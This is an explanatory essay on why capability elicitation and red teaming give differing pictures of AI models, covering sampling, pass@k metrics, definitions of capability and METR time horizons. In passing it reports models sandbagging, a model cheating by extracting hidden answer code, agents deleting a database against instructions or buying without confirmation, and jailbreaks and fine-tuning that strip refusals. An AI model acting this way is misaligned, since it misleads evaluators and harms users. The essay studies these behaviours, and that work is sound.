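# Why capability elicitation and red teaming give opposite pictures of what AI models can do

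## What are the two kinds of testing, and where do they disagree?

In late 2026 the strongest AI models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day, yet they still miss some elementary questions when asked repeatedly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a human expert around 12 hours, with a wide uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every repeat and close variant of a question correctly.

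These results come from different kinds of testing. Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give on a task, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Failure-finding means searching for inputs or conditions under which a model does badly, and recording them. An elicitor may report that a model can write a large program while a failure-finder reports that it miscounts the coffee mugs in a photograph, and both may be right.

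### What the testers are working with

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. Its initial input is the prompt, which consists of the user's question, the developer's standing instructions and any attached documents or pictures. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete.

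The picking usually involves chance, which is why people speak of sampling an answer. If token *i* has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much chance comes in. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 0. At T = 1 the software picks the higher-scoring token 88% of the time, at T = 0.5 it does so 98% of the time, and at T = 2 only 73%. An unlucky token early in a long calculation can send everything after it the wrong way, so the same prompt may bring a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. Turning the temperature down to zero does not entirely cure this, because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can also change the output. A model's success on a task is therefore a rate, and a tester has to decide how many attempts to make and how to count them.

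A model by itself only produces text. To let it do things, engineers build a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. In a simple scaffold for programming, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the prompt, and the model writes its next command. The loop continues until the model submits its work or the budget runs out. People call a model in such a loop an agent. The same model can get quite different scores with different scaffolds.

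Unlike prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and an evaluator with the right access can use it to remove those refusals, often with few examples.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a typical one, with 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions across dozens of academic subjects. It was written because the leading models already scored above 90% on popular older benchmarks. Elicitors use benchmarks to try to push a model's score up, and failure-finders use them to look at what the model still gets wrong.

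*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores can mislead in either direction. They can overstate a model's ability because developers can train on any task precise enough to mark automatically, and because test questions leak into training data. But an agent that could do the job may also fail because a website showed it a CAPTCHA or cut off its access for making too many requests.

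### Looking for the most a model can do

Capability elicitation grew out of dangerous-capability evaluation, the attempt to find out before release whether a model could help someone build a weapon, attack computer systems or operate beyond human control. In an early case in 2023, the group that later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers. The group found GPT-4 ineffective at this, but it had no way to fine-tune the model, so it could not say how a version trained for these tasks would have done.

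That caveat explains most of what elicitors do. They care about the best performance because the people they worry about will not use the model as released. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can fine-tune the model for as long as they like. Even when only the developer holds the weights, millions of users will try prompts and tools that no evaluator thought of. A developer may also have tuned a model to do badly on the test specifically, and active elicitation makes that harder to hide.

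AI companies' own staff, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and outside groups like METR do the work, which depends heavily on access. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding scaffold. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary.

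Elicitors judge a model by whether it can finish a task. When a run fails because the scaffold cut off half the instructions, or because the model refused on ethical grounds, the elicitor fixes the problem and runs the task again, since neither failure is much evidence about ability. Kapoor and colleagues defend this focus on the best case by arguing that what an agent can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread, and that institutions need the warning. They concede that a single success is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

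Elicitors fear understating a danger. This can happen when testers put in too little effort or when a model sandbags, which means it performs below its ability in a test, by its own strategy or by its developer's design. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for sandbagging in OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not holding back on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also raised METR's confidence that the measurements were not misleading, so part of that confidence rests on the developer's word.

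Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. They can argue that a model falls short of some dangerous level only while they have tasks that it fails. Once it passes nearly all of them, the score no longer sets an upper limit on its ability. Cotra gives this as one reason for the very wide interval around the 12-hour estimate. New tasks are expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, just to measure how long people take, would require at least 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

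### Looking for where a model breaks

Failure-finding is the older kind of testing. Armies have long run exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Computer-security firms took up the practice, hiring attackers to try to break into a client's systems and report the weaknesses they find. Machine learning got its own version in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

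Robustness testers reword an instruction or change the format of a date and see whether performance holds up, with no attacker involved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and excludes deliberate attacks. It draws on aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where engineers quantify rare disasters separately instead of including them in an average. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

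It is hard even to approach such a figure by testing alone. If an agent completes 100 independent runs without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.97 to the power of 100 is just under 5%). Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a mistake.

A result here is a failure that other people can see and reproduce. Kelly and colleagues at Google first collected social-media posts in which users showed off elementary mistakes by new models. They then wrote their own questions, and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind has since opened the search to the public, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail.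 Questions picked this way are good evidence that certain weaknesses exist, but poor evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the selection threw out every question that all five models got right every time.

Testers who look for failures worry about certifying a system that then breaks. Rabanser and colleagues describe three agents that had looked capable in internal assessments. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live company database against explicit instructions, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice.

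They add that an average score doesn't show what kind of failures users will encounter. Suppose agent A always fails the same ten tasks out of a hundred, while agent B fails each task one time in ten. Both average 90%, but only agent A's users can learn which tasks not to give it.

### Two uses of "red teaming"

AI companies use the term "red teaming" for both kinds of testing, which makes their reports easy to misread. Before it released GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts as red teamers, and some of them tried to find out how much the model could help a person who wanted dangerous chemicals. Their work was capability elicitation, because they were looking for what the model could do well, while a security red team looks for ways to make the system fail.

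Jailbreaks make the two kinds of testing even harder to separate. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, so the transcript shows both that the safeguard failed and some of what the model can do without it. It seems most sensible to sort such work by what the tester records. Counting the prompts that got through is failure-finding, while judging how useful the resulting instructions would be to a poisoner is elicitation. From here on, "red teaming" means failure-finding only, whatever a company may call its own tests.

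### Where the disagreement lies

The two traditions share many of their people. METR is best known for the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. But METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also found a failure of conduct. The model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. The time-horizon figure depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

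*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, also gives a mixed picture. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, the exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can mark. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

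Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote both of the 2026 papers described above. In the reliability study, they and their co-authors found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. In the other paper, they had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of model capabilities, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

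Most of these pairs of findings do not logically conflict. A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task, and a single failure shows that it does not always do it. Both kinds of testing provide weaker evidence when they do not find what they are looking for. A tester who fails to elicit a capability may have used the wrong prompt, and one who finds no failures may have stopped too soon.

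The main disagreement is over what a failure implies for tasks nobody has tested. Elicitors tend to see the failure as an obstacle that a better scaffold would remove, while failure-finders tend to see it as a sample of what users will get. For example, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier and more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Training may have made models good mainly at work a computer can grade, or the employees' tasks may have been harder or relied on background knowledge that nobody had put in the prompt. We can't distinguish these explanations from the gap alone.

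## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

If a model fixes a software bug in one attempt out of five, one tester may say that it can fix the bug and another that it can't, even though they agree on the result of every attempt. This loose use of "can" causes part of the disagreement over what a failure implies. Linguists and psychologists faced the same problem when studying people, infants and chimpanzees, and AI evaluators have borrowed their vocabulary.

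### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it. People who know the grammar of their language still make false starts and change plan mid-sentence, because they get distracted and have limited memory. Linguists therefore have to infer what people know from speech that reflects it imperfectly.

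The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. It can reveal an ability that poor performance hides. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but when experimenters show them an object floating unsupported, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know something about gravity but lack motor control. The distinction can also help confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, even though signing didn't depend on his vocal tract.

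Firestone found machine counterparts to both. Image classifiers confidently labelled a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle". The label looked absurd, but when experimenters made people choose from the classifiers' own list of labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. In the other case, nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People learn one of these problems from six examples, but the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million.

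*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines a language model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't mention knowledge. The paper describes three things that can hide this competence. First, the test may require something besides the competence it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank asked models which is the better sentence, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and often got worse results than when they compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Second, the model may get too little computation, as when it has to answer without writing out its working. Third, one process inside the network may interfere with another. Small networks trained on a kind of addition kept making mistakes after they had learned a general method, because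 memorized answers interfered with it.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests identifying a model's competence with the probabilities it assigns and its performance with its prompted answers. This works for grammar, where one can compare the probabilities of two sentences. It's much less clear which probabilities would show whether an agent can build a phone app.

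### Two definitions of capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from what they take to be the field's working assumption, that a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some set of conditions, including the prompt and sampling settings. They think this counts too many things as capabilities, because a model can be reliably right by coincidence. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model can give the correct answer without adding the numbers.

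So they add a clause about trying. A model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries" to. A model counts as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, so the definition doesn't assume that models have intentions. They propose a test for this. The tester first makes a change that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, which should change the answer, and then one that doesn't matter, such as replacing "+" with "plus", which shouldn't. Outputs that fail are discarded, and the tester calculates the success rate from the rest. A model told to always output 57 would also give that answer to 24 + 34, so its correct answer to 23 + 34 doesn't count.

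On Harding and Sharadin's account, safety training mostly makes a model try less often, without changing how well it does when it tries, which explains why elicitors don't treat a refusal as inability. They acknowledge that the account has trouble if safety training works so well that no prompt can make the model try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, though most people would say it had lost the ability. They mention an amendment that would handle this case.

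Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, come to the problem from statistics. They argue that a benchmark score is an inference, because anyone who reads it as a measure of ability has already assumed a theory of how ability produces answers. The usual theory is that mistakes are random and cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson instead write the result on question *i* as

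φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + ε_i

where θ_i is the model's true success rate on that question, s(x_i) is the lift or drag that comes from its particular wording x_i, and ε_i is random noise. Running the same wording again and again averages out the noise but leaves s in place. Add 0.1 to θ_i and take 0.1 from s(x_i), and the formula predicts exactly the same results, so no number of runs on a single wording can separate the two. Their remedy is to write many natural rewordings of each question and average over them, on the assumption that the wording effects then cancel.

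Jo and Wilson compared scores from the original wording with scores from rewordings, using seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by as much as 15 percentage points and in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the difference reached 8 points. Those models are old now, and Jo and Wilson expect steadier models to need fewer rewordings. But a score from a single wording can still be misleading for any model that is at all sensitive to wording.

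The two definitions can disagree about the same model. Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions under which a model performs best, while Jo and Wilson average its performance over the prompt wordings it might be given. A model that does very well with one wording and poorly with nine others is capable by the first definition but mediocre by the second.

### Three strengths of "can"

Let r(c) be the share of attempts on which a model succeeds at a task under conditions c, and let t be the success rate the tester requires.

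| Claim | In symbols | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds under some conditions | max r(c) ≥ t | One set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds | Failure under every set of conditions |
| The model usually succeeds | average r(c) ≥ t | A high average over a fair sample of ordinary conditions | A low average over such a sample |
| The model succeeds under all ordinary conditions | min r(c) ≥ t | A long and varied search that finds no weak spot | One ordinary set of conditions under which it does badly |

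Elicitation can show that a model succeeds under some conditions, while failure-finding can identify ordinary conditions under which it doesn't succeed reliably. Suppose a tester requires a 90% success rate, and a model succeeds 98% of the time with each of nine ordinary wordings of a task but 40% of the time with a tenth. Someone eliciting the capability reports 98%, someone looking for failures reports 40%, and both are right. The average across the ten wordings is about 92%, so the model also usually succeeds.

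If the proportions were reversed, so that the model got 98% with one wording and 40% with the other nine, the average would drop to 46%, but the elicitor and the failure-finder would still publish the same two numbers. Even together, their reports don't show what a typical user will get. Measuring that takes a fair sample of ordinary conditions, which neither has any particular reason to draw. The common ways of counting repeated attempts are similarly skewed, with pass@k (the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts) closer to the weakest claim and pass^k (the share solved in all k) closer to the strongest.

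Researchers who define "capability" in passing often pick one of these strengths without discussing the others. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires a high average over questions and prompts that also holds up under small changes of wording, which puts its definition between the second claim and the third. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern over groups of similar questions, so it treats a single failed question as an observation, not yet a diagnosis.

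### Does one success show ability?

Elicitors tend to reason that one success shows ability while one failure doesn't show inability. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it does it.
2. A success is a case of the model doing the task under some conditions.
3. So one success shows that the model can do the task.
4. A model can't do a task only if it fails under all conditions.
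5. A failure covers only the conditions of that run.
6. So one failure doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

The argument is valid, so any problem must be in its premises. Philosophers have disputed the first premise for decades. Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, imagines a stranger who runs into the sea with a surfboard and rides a great wave to the shore. The stranger may be a champion surfer or may just have been lucky. J. L. Austin held that a golfer who sinks a putt had the ability to sink it, and Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the same principle against the view that ability requires control. *Ability and Possibility* offers a resolution, which is that "can" has two readings and an accidental success is enough for only one of them.

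Evaluators mostly need the more demanding reading, because they want to predict what the model will do next time. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could print a correct proof of a hard theorem by luck, but that wouldn't help anyone predict its next output. A single success is therefore stronger evidence when chance is less likely to have produced it. Random guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, but would almost never produce a long working program. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) guards against lucky guesses by calling a task feasible only if the model's chance of solving it is above a set minimum. It calls a task unstable if that chance is below the minimum but not near zero.

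The second premise is also doubtful, because a model may appear to do a task while doing something else. Harding and Sharadin cite researchers who found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its answers were poor evidence of causal reasoning. BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as answering yes when the two sentences shared most of their words. Its performance fell when testers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Hints in the prompt can also make a success misleading, as with the order to output 57. Ruling out these explanations requires new questions and several variations, and therefore much more than one success.

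The part of the argument about failure holds up better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer in the format a test requires but shows the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. But the argument shows only that a single failure doesn't establish inability. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure supports the conclusion that a model lacks an ability when no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. Each serious but failed attempt at elicitation rules out one such explanation.

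Each failed attempt to elicit an ability lowers the probability that the model has it, though never to zero. Suppose a tester thinks a model is 50% likely to have some ability, and that each elicitation method would bring it out 60% of the time if it were there. After one method fails, the probability that the model has the ability drops to 29% (0.4 divided by 1.4), and after three it is 6%. The 6% figure assumes that the methods fail independently. Three prompts written by the same person probably miss the same things, so their failure should lower the probability by less.

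People can also agree on every result and still disagree about whether a model has an ability, if they define the ability differently. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as the average person or better. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. The drop shows a weakness in analogical reasoning only if counting is part of that ability, and more runs of the same puzzles wouldn't settle whether it is.

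### When help becomes part of the performance

If testers can change the conditions of a test, they need a limit on how much those conditions can contribute to the result. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if it shows that capability with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

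Examiners face the same problem when students use notes. A student who can't do a sum in her head but can do it on paper knows how to do it. A formula sheet gives her more help, but she still has to choose and apply the right formula. If her notes contain the answers, the exam tests only whether she can copy. Examiners can deal with most of this by stating what students may bring and changing the numbers in the questions. Model testers can do much the same, though three cases are harder.

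Suppose a random generator like UNIFORM is paired with a perfect checker, a program that can always tell a right answer from a wrong one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the pair will find a one-token answer after about 100,000 attempts on average, which a computer can do quickly. The pair can answer the question, but only because the checker does all the selecting. If the answer is a particular string of ten tokens, the pair needs about 10^50 attempts and will never finish. Now suppose a language model replaces the generator and finds the same ten-token answer once in a thousand attempts. The checker still has to pick the right answer out of a thousand, but the model has done most of the search. Singling out the answer takes about 166 yes-or-no choices, and the checker supplies about 10 of them. A success that relied on a checker can therefore still be evidence of what the model can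 do, though the model should not get credit for the checker's selection.

The second case is a scaffold that contains the solution. If the scaffold for a hacking test includes a working attack program and the model just has to run it, success shows only that the model can run a program. Real scaffolds are seldom this crude, but many break a task into the right steps, so the model doesn't have to do that planning. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that take in pictures as well as text, has a method that would help here. It measures success on a step with no help, with correct results for the earlier steps supplied, and with wrong ones supplied. If a model succeeds 20% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the earlier steps done for it, it can do the last step but usually not the whole task. If wrong results lower its success rate below 20%, it was relying on whatever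 it was given. Harding and Sharadin would add that a very elaborate scaffold makes a new system, and that the tester should then attribute the results to that system.

Fine-tuning is the hardest of the three, because it changes the model itself. Ten solved problems are too few to teach programming, so a model that writes good programs after training on ten must have had nearly all of the skill beforehand. But ten thousand examples may well teach a narrow skill from scratch. Harding and Sharadin accept success after fine-tuning as indirect evidence. The fine-tuned model is strictly a different one, but if it needed very little training, the original probably had the ability already. They suggest using the amount of training as a measure of how hard an ability is to elicit.

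The number of examples can be a misleading sign of whether fine-tuning uncovered a skill or taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide skills unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the skills were there. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, but on multiple-choice questions the models needed a few hundred. A tester who assumed that more than a hundred examples meant teaching would have been wrong about the multiple-choice questions. Conversely, ten examples are enough to teach a vocabulary of ten words. It seems better to compare what the examples contain with what the model can do afterwards on problems they don't cover. Some cases will still be unclear. Greenblatt and colleagues note that in models without a password, it's hard to know whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability that safety training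 had hidden or restores one that it had removed.

### The attacker doesn't care who gets the credit

One objection is that users and attackers care about the result, not how much of it the model achieved alone. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by separating "the model can do this" from "a person can do this using the model". For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to make malicious software with a model that couldn't make it by itself. A memorized recipe for a poison is as dangerous as one the model worked out. Harding and Sharadin also note that for some harmful outputs, a single success may be enough to cause concern, which amounts to setting t very low.

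For safety purposes the reply seems right, but it still matters how much the model contributed. If the scaffold already contained the attack program, its builder had the program without the model, and the model added little. The relevant comparison is between what people can do with the model and what the same people could do without it. The source of a success also matters because a model that can work out attacks may find one for a target that nobody has tried, whereas a memorized attack works on the targets it was written for.

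Looking only at the whole system can also hide a danger. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every harmful output before it reaches the user. The model can still produce those outputs even though the filtered system can't, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter.

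## How can the same runs give both a near-perfect and a poor score?

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times and succeeds eight times. Its developer could report a success rate of 80%. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a framework for testing agents, shows that the same ten runs also support a score of 100%, the estimated chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and a score of 2.2%, the estimated chance that all eight do.

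### Three ways to count successes

Evaluators call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate on a single attempt. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. A model with a 90% success rate per attempt therefore has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of 65.6%. With a 50% success rate and eight attempts, the figures are 99.6% and 0.4%, so one tester could report that the model nearly always solves the task and another that it almost never does. Both scores move further from the single-attempt success rate as k grows, so they are hard to interpret if the tester doesn't state k.

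The two measures come from different kinds of work. OpenAI researchers popularized pass@k in 2021 for programs written by AI, where tests show which of several programs works. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) notes that pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents. These agents meet a new customer each time, so doing better with the second customer doesn't help the first.

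Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. With n runs and c successes, the standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten. If two of the ten failed, only one choice contains nothing but successes, which gives the 2.2%. Every choice contains at least one success, which gives the 100%.

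*AgentWorld* treats the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. But an agent whose true success rate is 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 16.8% of the time (0.8⁸). The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but with ten runs and k = 8 it can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. The estimate becomes useful when a tester averages it over many tasks or runs each task more times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* does both, with 507 business tasks and 20 runs of each.

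According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), much of the literature reports only pass@1, too often from a single run, and too few papers state how many runs they used. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when every run succeeds, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes. But after six successes in six runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 61% at the 95% confidence level.

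### Is the model inconsistent, or unable?

Repeated attempts show which of two models with the same 90% average fails unpredictably and which always fails the same tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Always solves nine tasks in ten, never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first model is inconsistent, and retrying fixes nearly all of its failures. The second lacks some ability that a tenth of the tasks require, so retrying doesn't help. The first model therefore ranks higher by pass@4, and the second by pass^4. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports both measures for this reason, and takes a large gap between them to mean that a model can complete a task sometimes but not consistently.

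A real model's success rate varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third, and its results varied on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of those, its average would be 50%, its pass@8 about 67% and its pass^8 about 33%. A tester who put the 50% average straight into the formulas would get a pass@8 of 99.6%, which is far too high, and a pass^8 of 0.4%, which is far too low. The tester has to apply the formulas to each task and then average the results.

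Something similar can happen within a single task, because attempts may not be independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that repeated runs can share a hidden condition, such as a prompt template or leftover data in a cache. Suppose an agent always succeeds when a certain website is up, which is nine days in ten, and always fails when it is down. If the tester makes all four attempts on the same day, pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. The paper suggests comparing the observed scores with those the formulas predict and investigating any large difference.

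The score also depends on what counts as the same task. Kim, Gu and colleagues took school mathematics problems and varied the numbers in them. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from a small set of values, including ones that required multiplying 35 by 43. The model is inconsistent if the task is "solve this kind of problem", but if each set of numbers is a separate task, it is dependable on most of them and bad at a few.

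### What a checker is worth

Testers have the answer key when they calculate pass@k, but a user who gets eight different answers usually doesn't, and needs a checker to pick out the right one.

The best checkers are in mathematics, where programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some theorem in one attempt out of a hundred. A mathematician can run 500 attempts, have Lean reject the bad ones, and get a valid proof 99.3% of the time. The 1% success rate matters mainly because it determines how much computing the mathematician has to pay for. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

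Most checkers are less reliable than Lean. The test suites that software developers use, for example, accept some incorrect programs. If a model writes a correct program 1% of the time and the suite accepts 1% of the incorrect ones, only about half of the accepted programs are correct (0.01 divided by 0.0199). If the suite accepts 10% of the incorrect ones, that falls to about 9%. More attempts raise the chance that the suite accepts a program, but not the chance that an accepted program is correct. A model that succeeds less often therefore needs a more reliable checker.

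Without a checker, a user who picks an answer at random can expect only the pass@1 success rate. Taking the most common answer can help, but only if the model's errors are spread across different wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote over nine attempts would be right only 27% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

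A model can therefore have a high pass@k even when nobody can pick out its correct answers. Researchers may still want to know whether those answers exist. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pass@8 to check whether a model can produce a correct line of reasoning at all, which is a reasonable question about training. Pass@k is much less informative when guessing is easy. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options has a pass@8 of 90%.

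Retrying also requires that failures do no harm. A rejected proof wastes some computing time. If an agent deletes a customer's database, a checker can detect the mistake but can't undo it, so pass^k is more relevant.

### Reporting the best or worst of ten setups

Testers may try several setups as well as several attempts. Someone eliciting capabilities may try ten prompts or scaffolds and report the best score, while someone looking for failures tries ten variations and reports the worst. Even if the setups are equally good, the two reported scores will differ by chance.

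Suppose all ten setups have a true accuracy of 70%, and the tester tries each on 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The best of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, and the worst is as far below it. So the elicitor can expect to report about 77% and the failure-finder about 63%. With 1,000 questions per setup, the expected gap shrinks from 14 points to about 4.5.

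This assumes the errors are independent. If all ten setups get the same 100 questions, and the model always gets certain ones right and others wrong, the scores will be closer together. If some setups really are better, the highest score reflects both a real improvement and some luck.

A tester can remove the luck by choosing the setup on one group of questions and reporting its score on another. METR does this for its time horizons, picking a scaffold and fixing spurious failures on a small development set before running the model on a larger, separate test set. People looking for failures can likewise rerun the prompts that produced them. A question could get into Humanity's First Exam after one wrong answer in 20 attempts, which has a 64% chance of happening even if models get the question right 95% of the time.

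### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon also starts from repeated runs, but relates success to task length. To measure length, METR times skilled people attempting each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and 31 of them take eight hours or longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically got about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

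METR then runs the model several times on every task, with a program marking each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results. A note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) gives the formula, which can be rewritten as

success rate on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, giving less weight to each task that has many similar ones in the suite. The horizon for any other success rate q follows from the same two numbers:

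horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For q = 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard curve gave 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about ten. A headline about 12-hour tasks and a complaint that the model can't be trusted beyond an hour could both come from that curve. Even 80% is a modest standard, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time on a task will succeed on four independent attempts in a row only 41% of the time.

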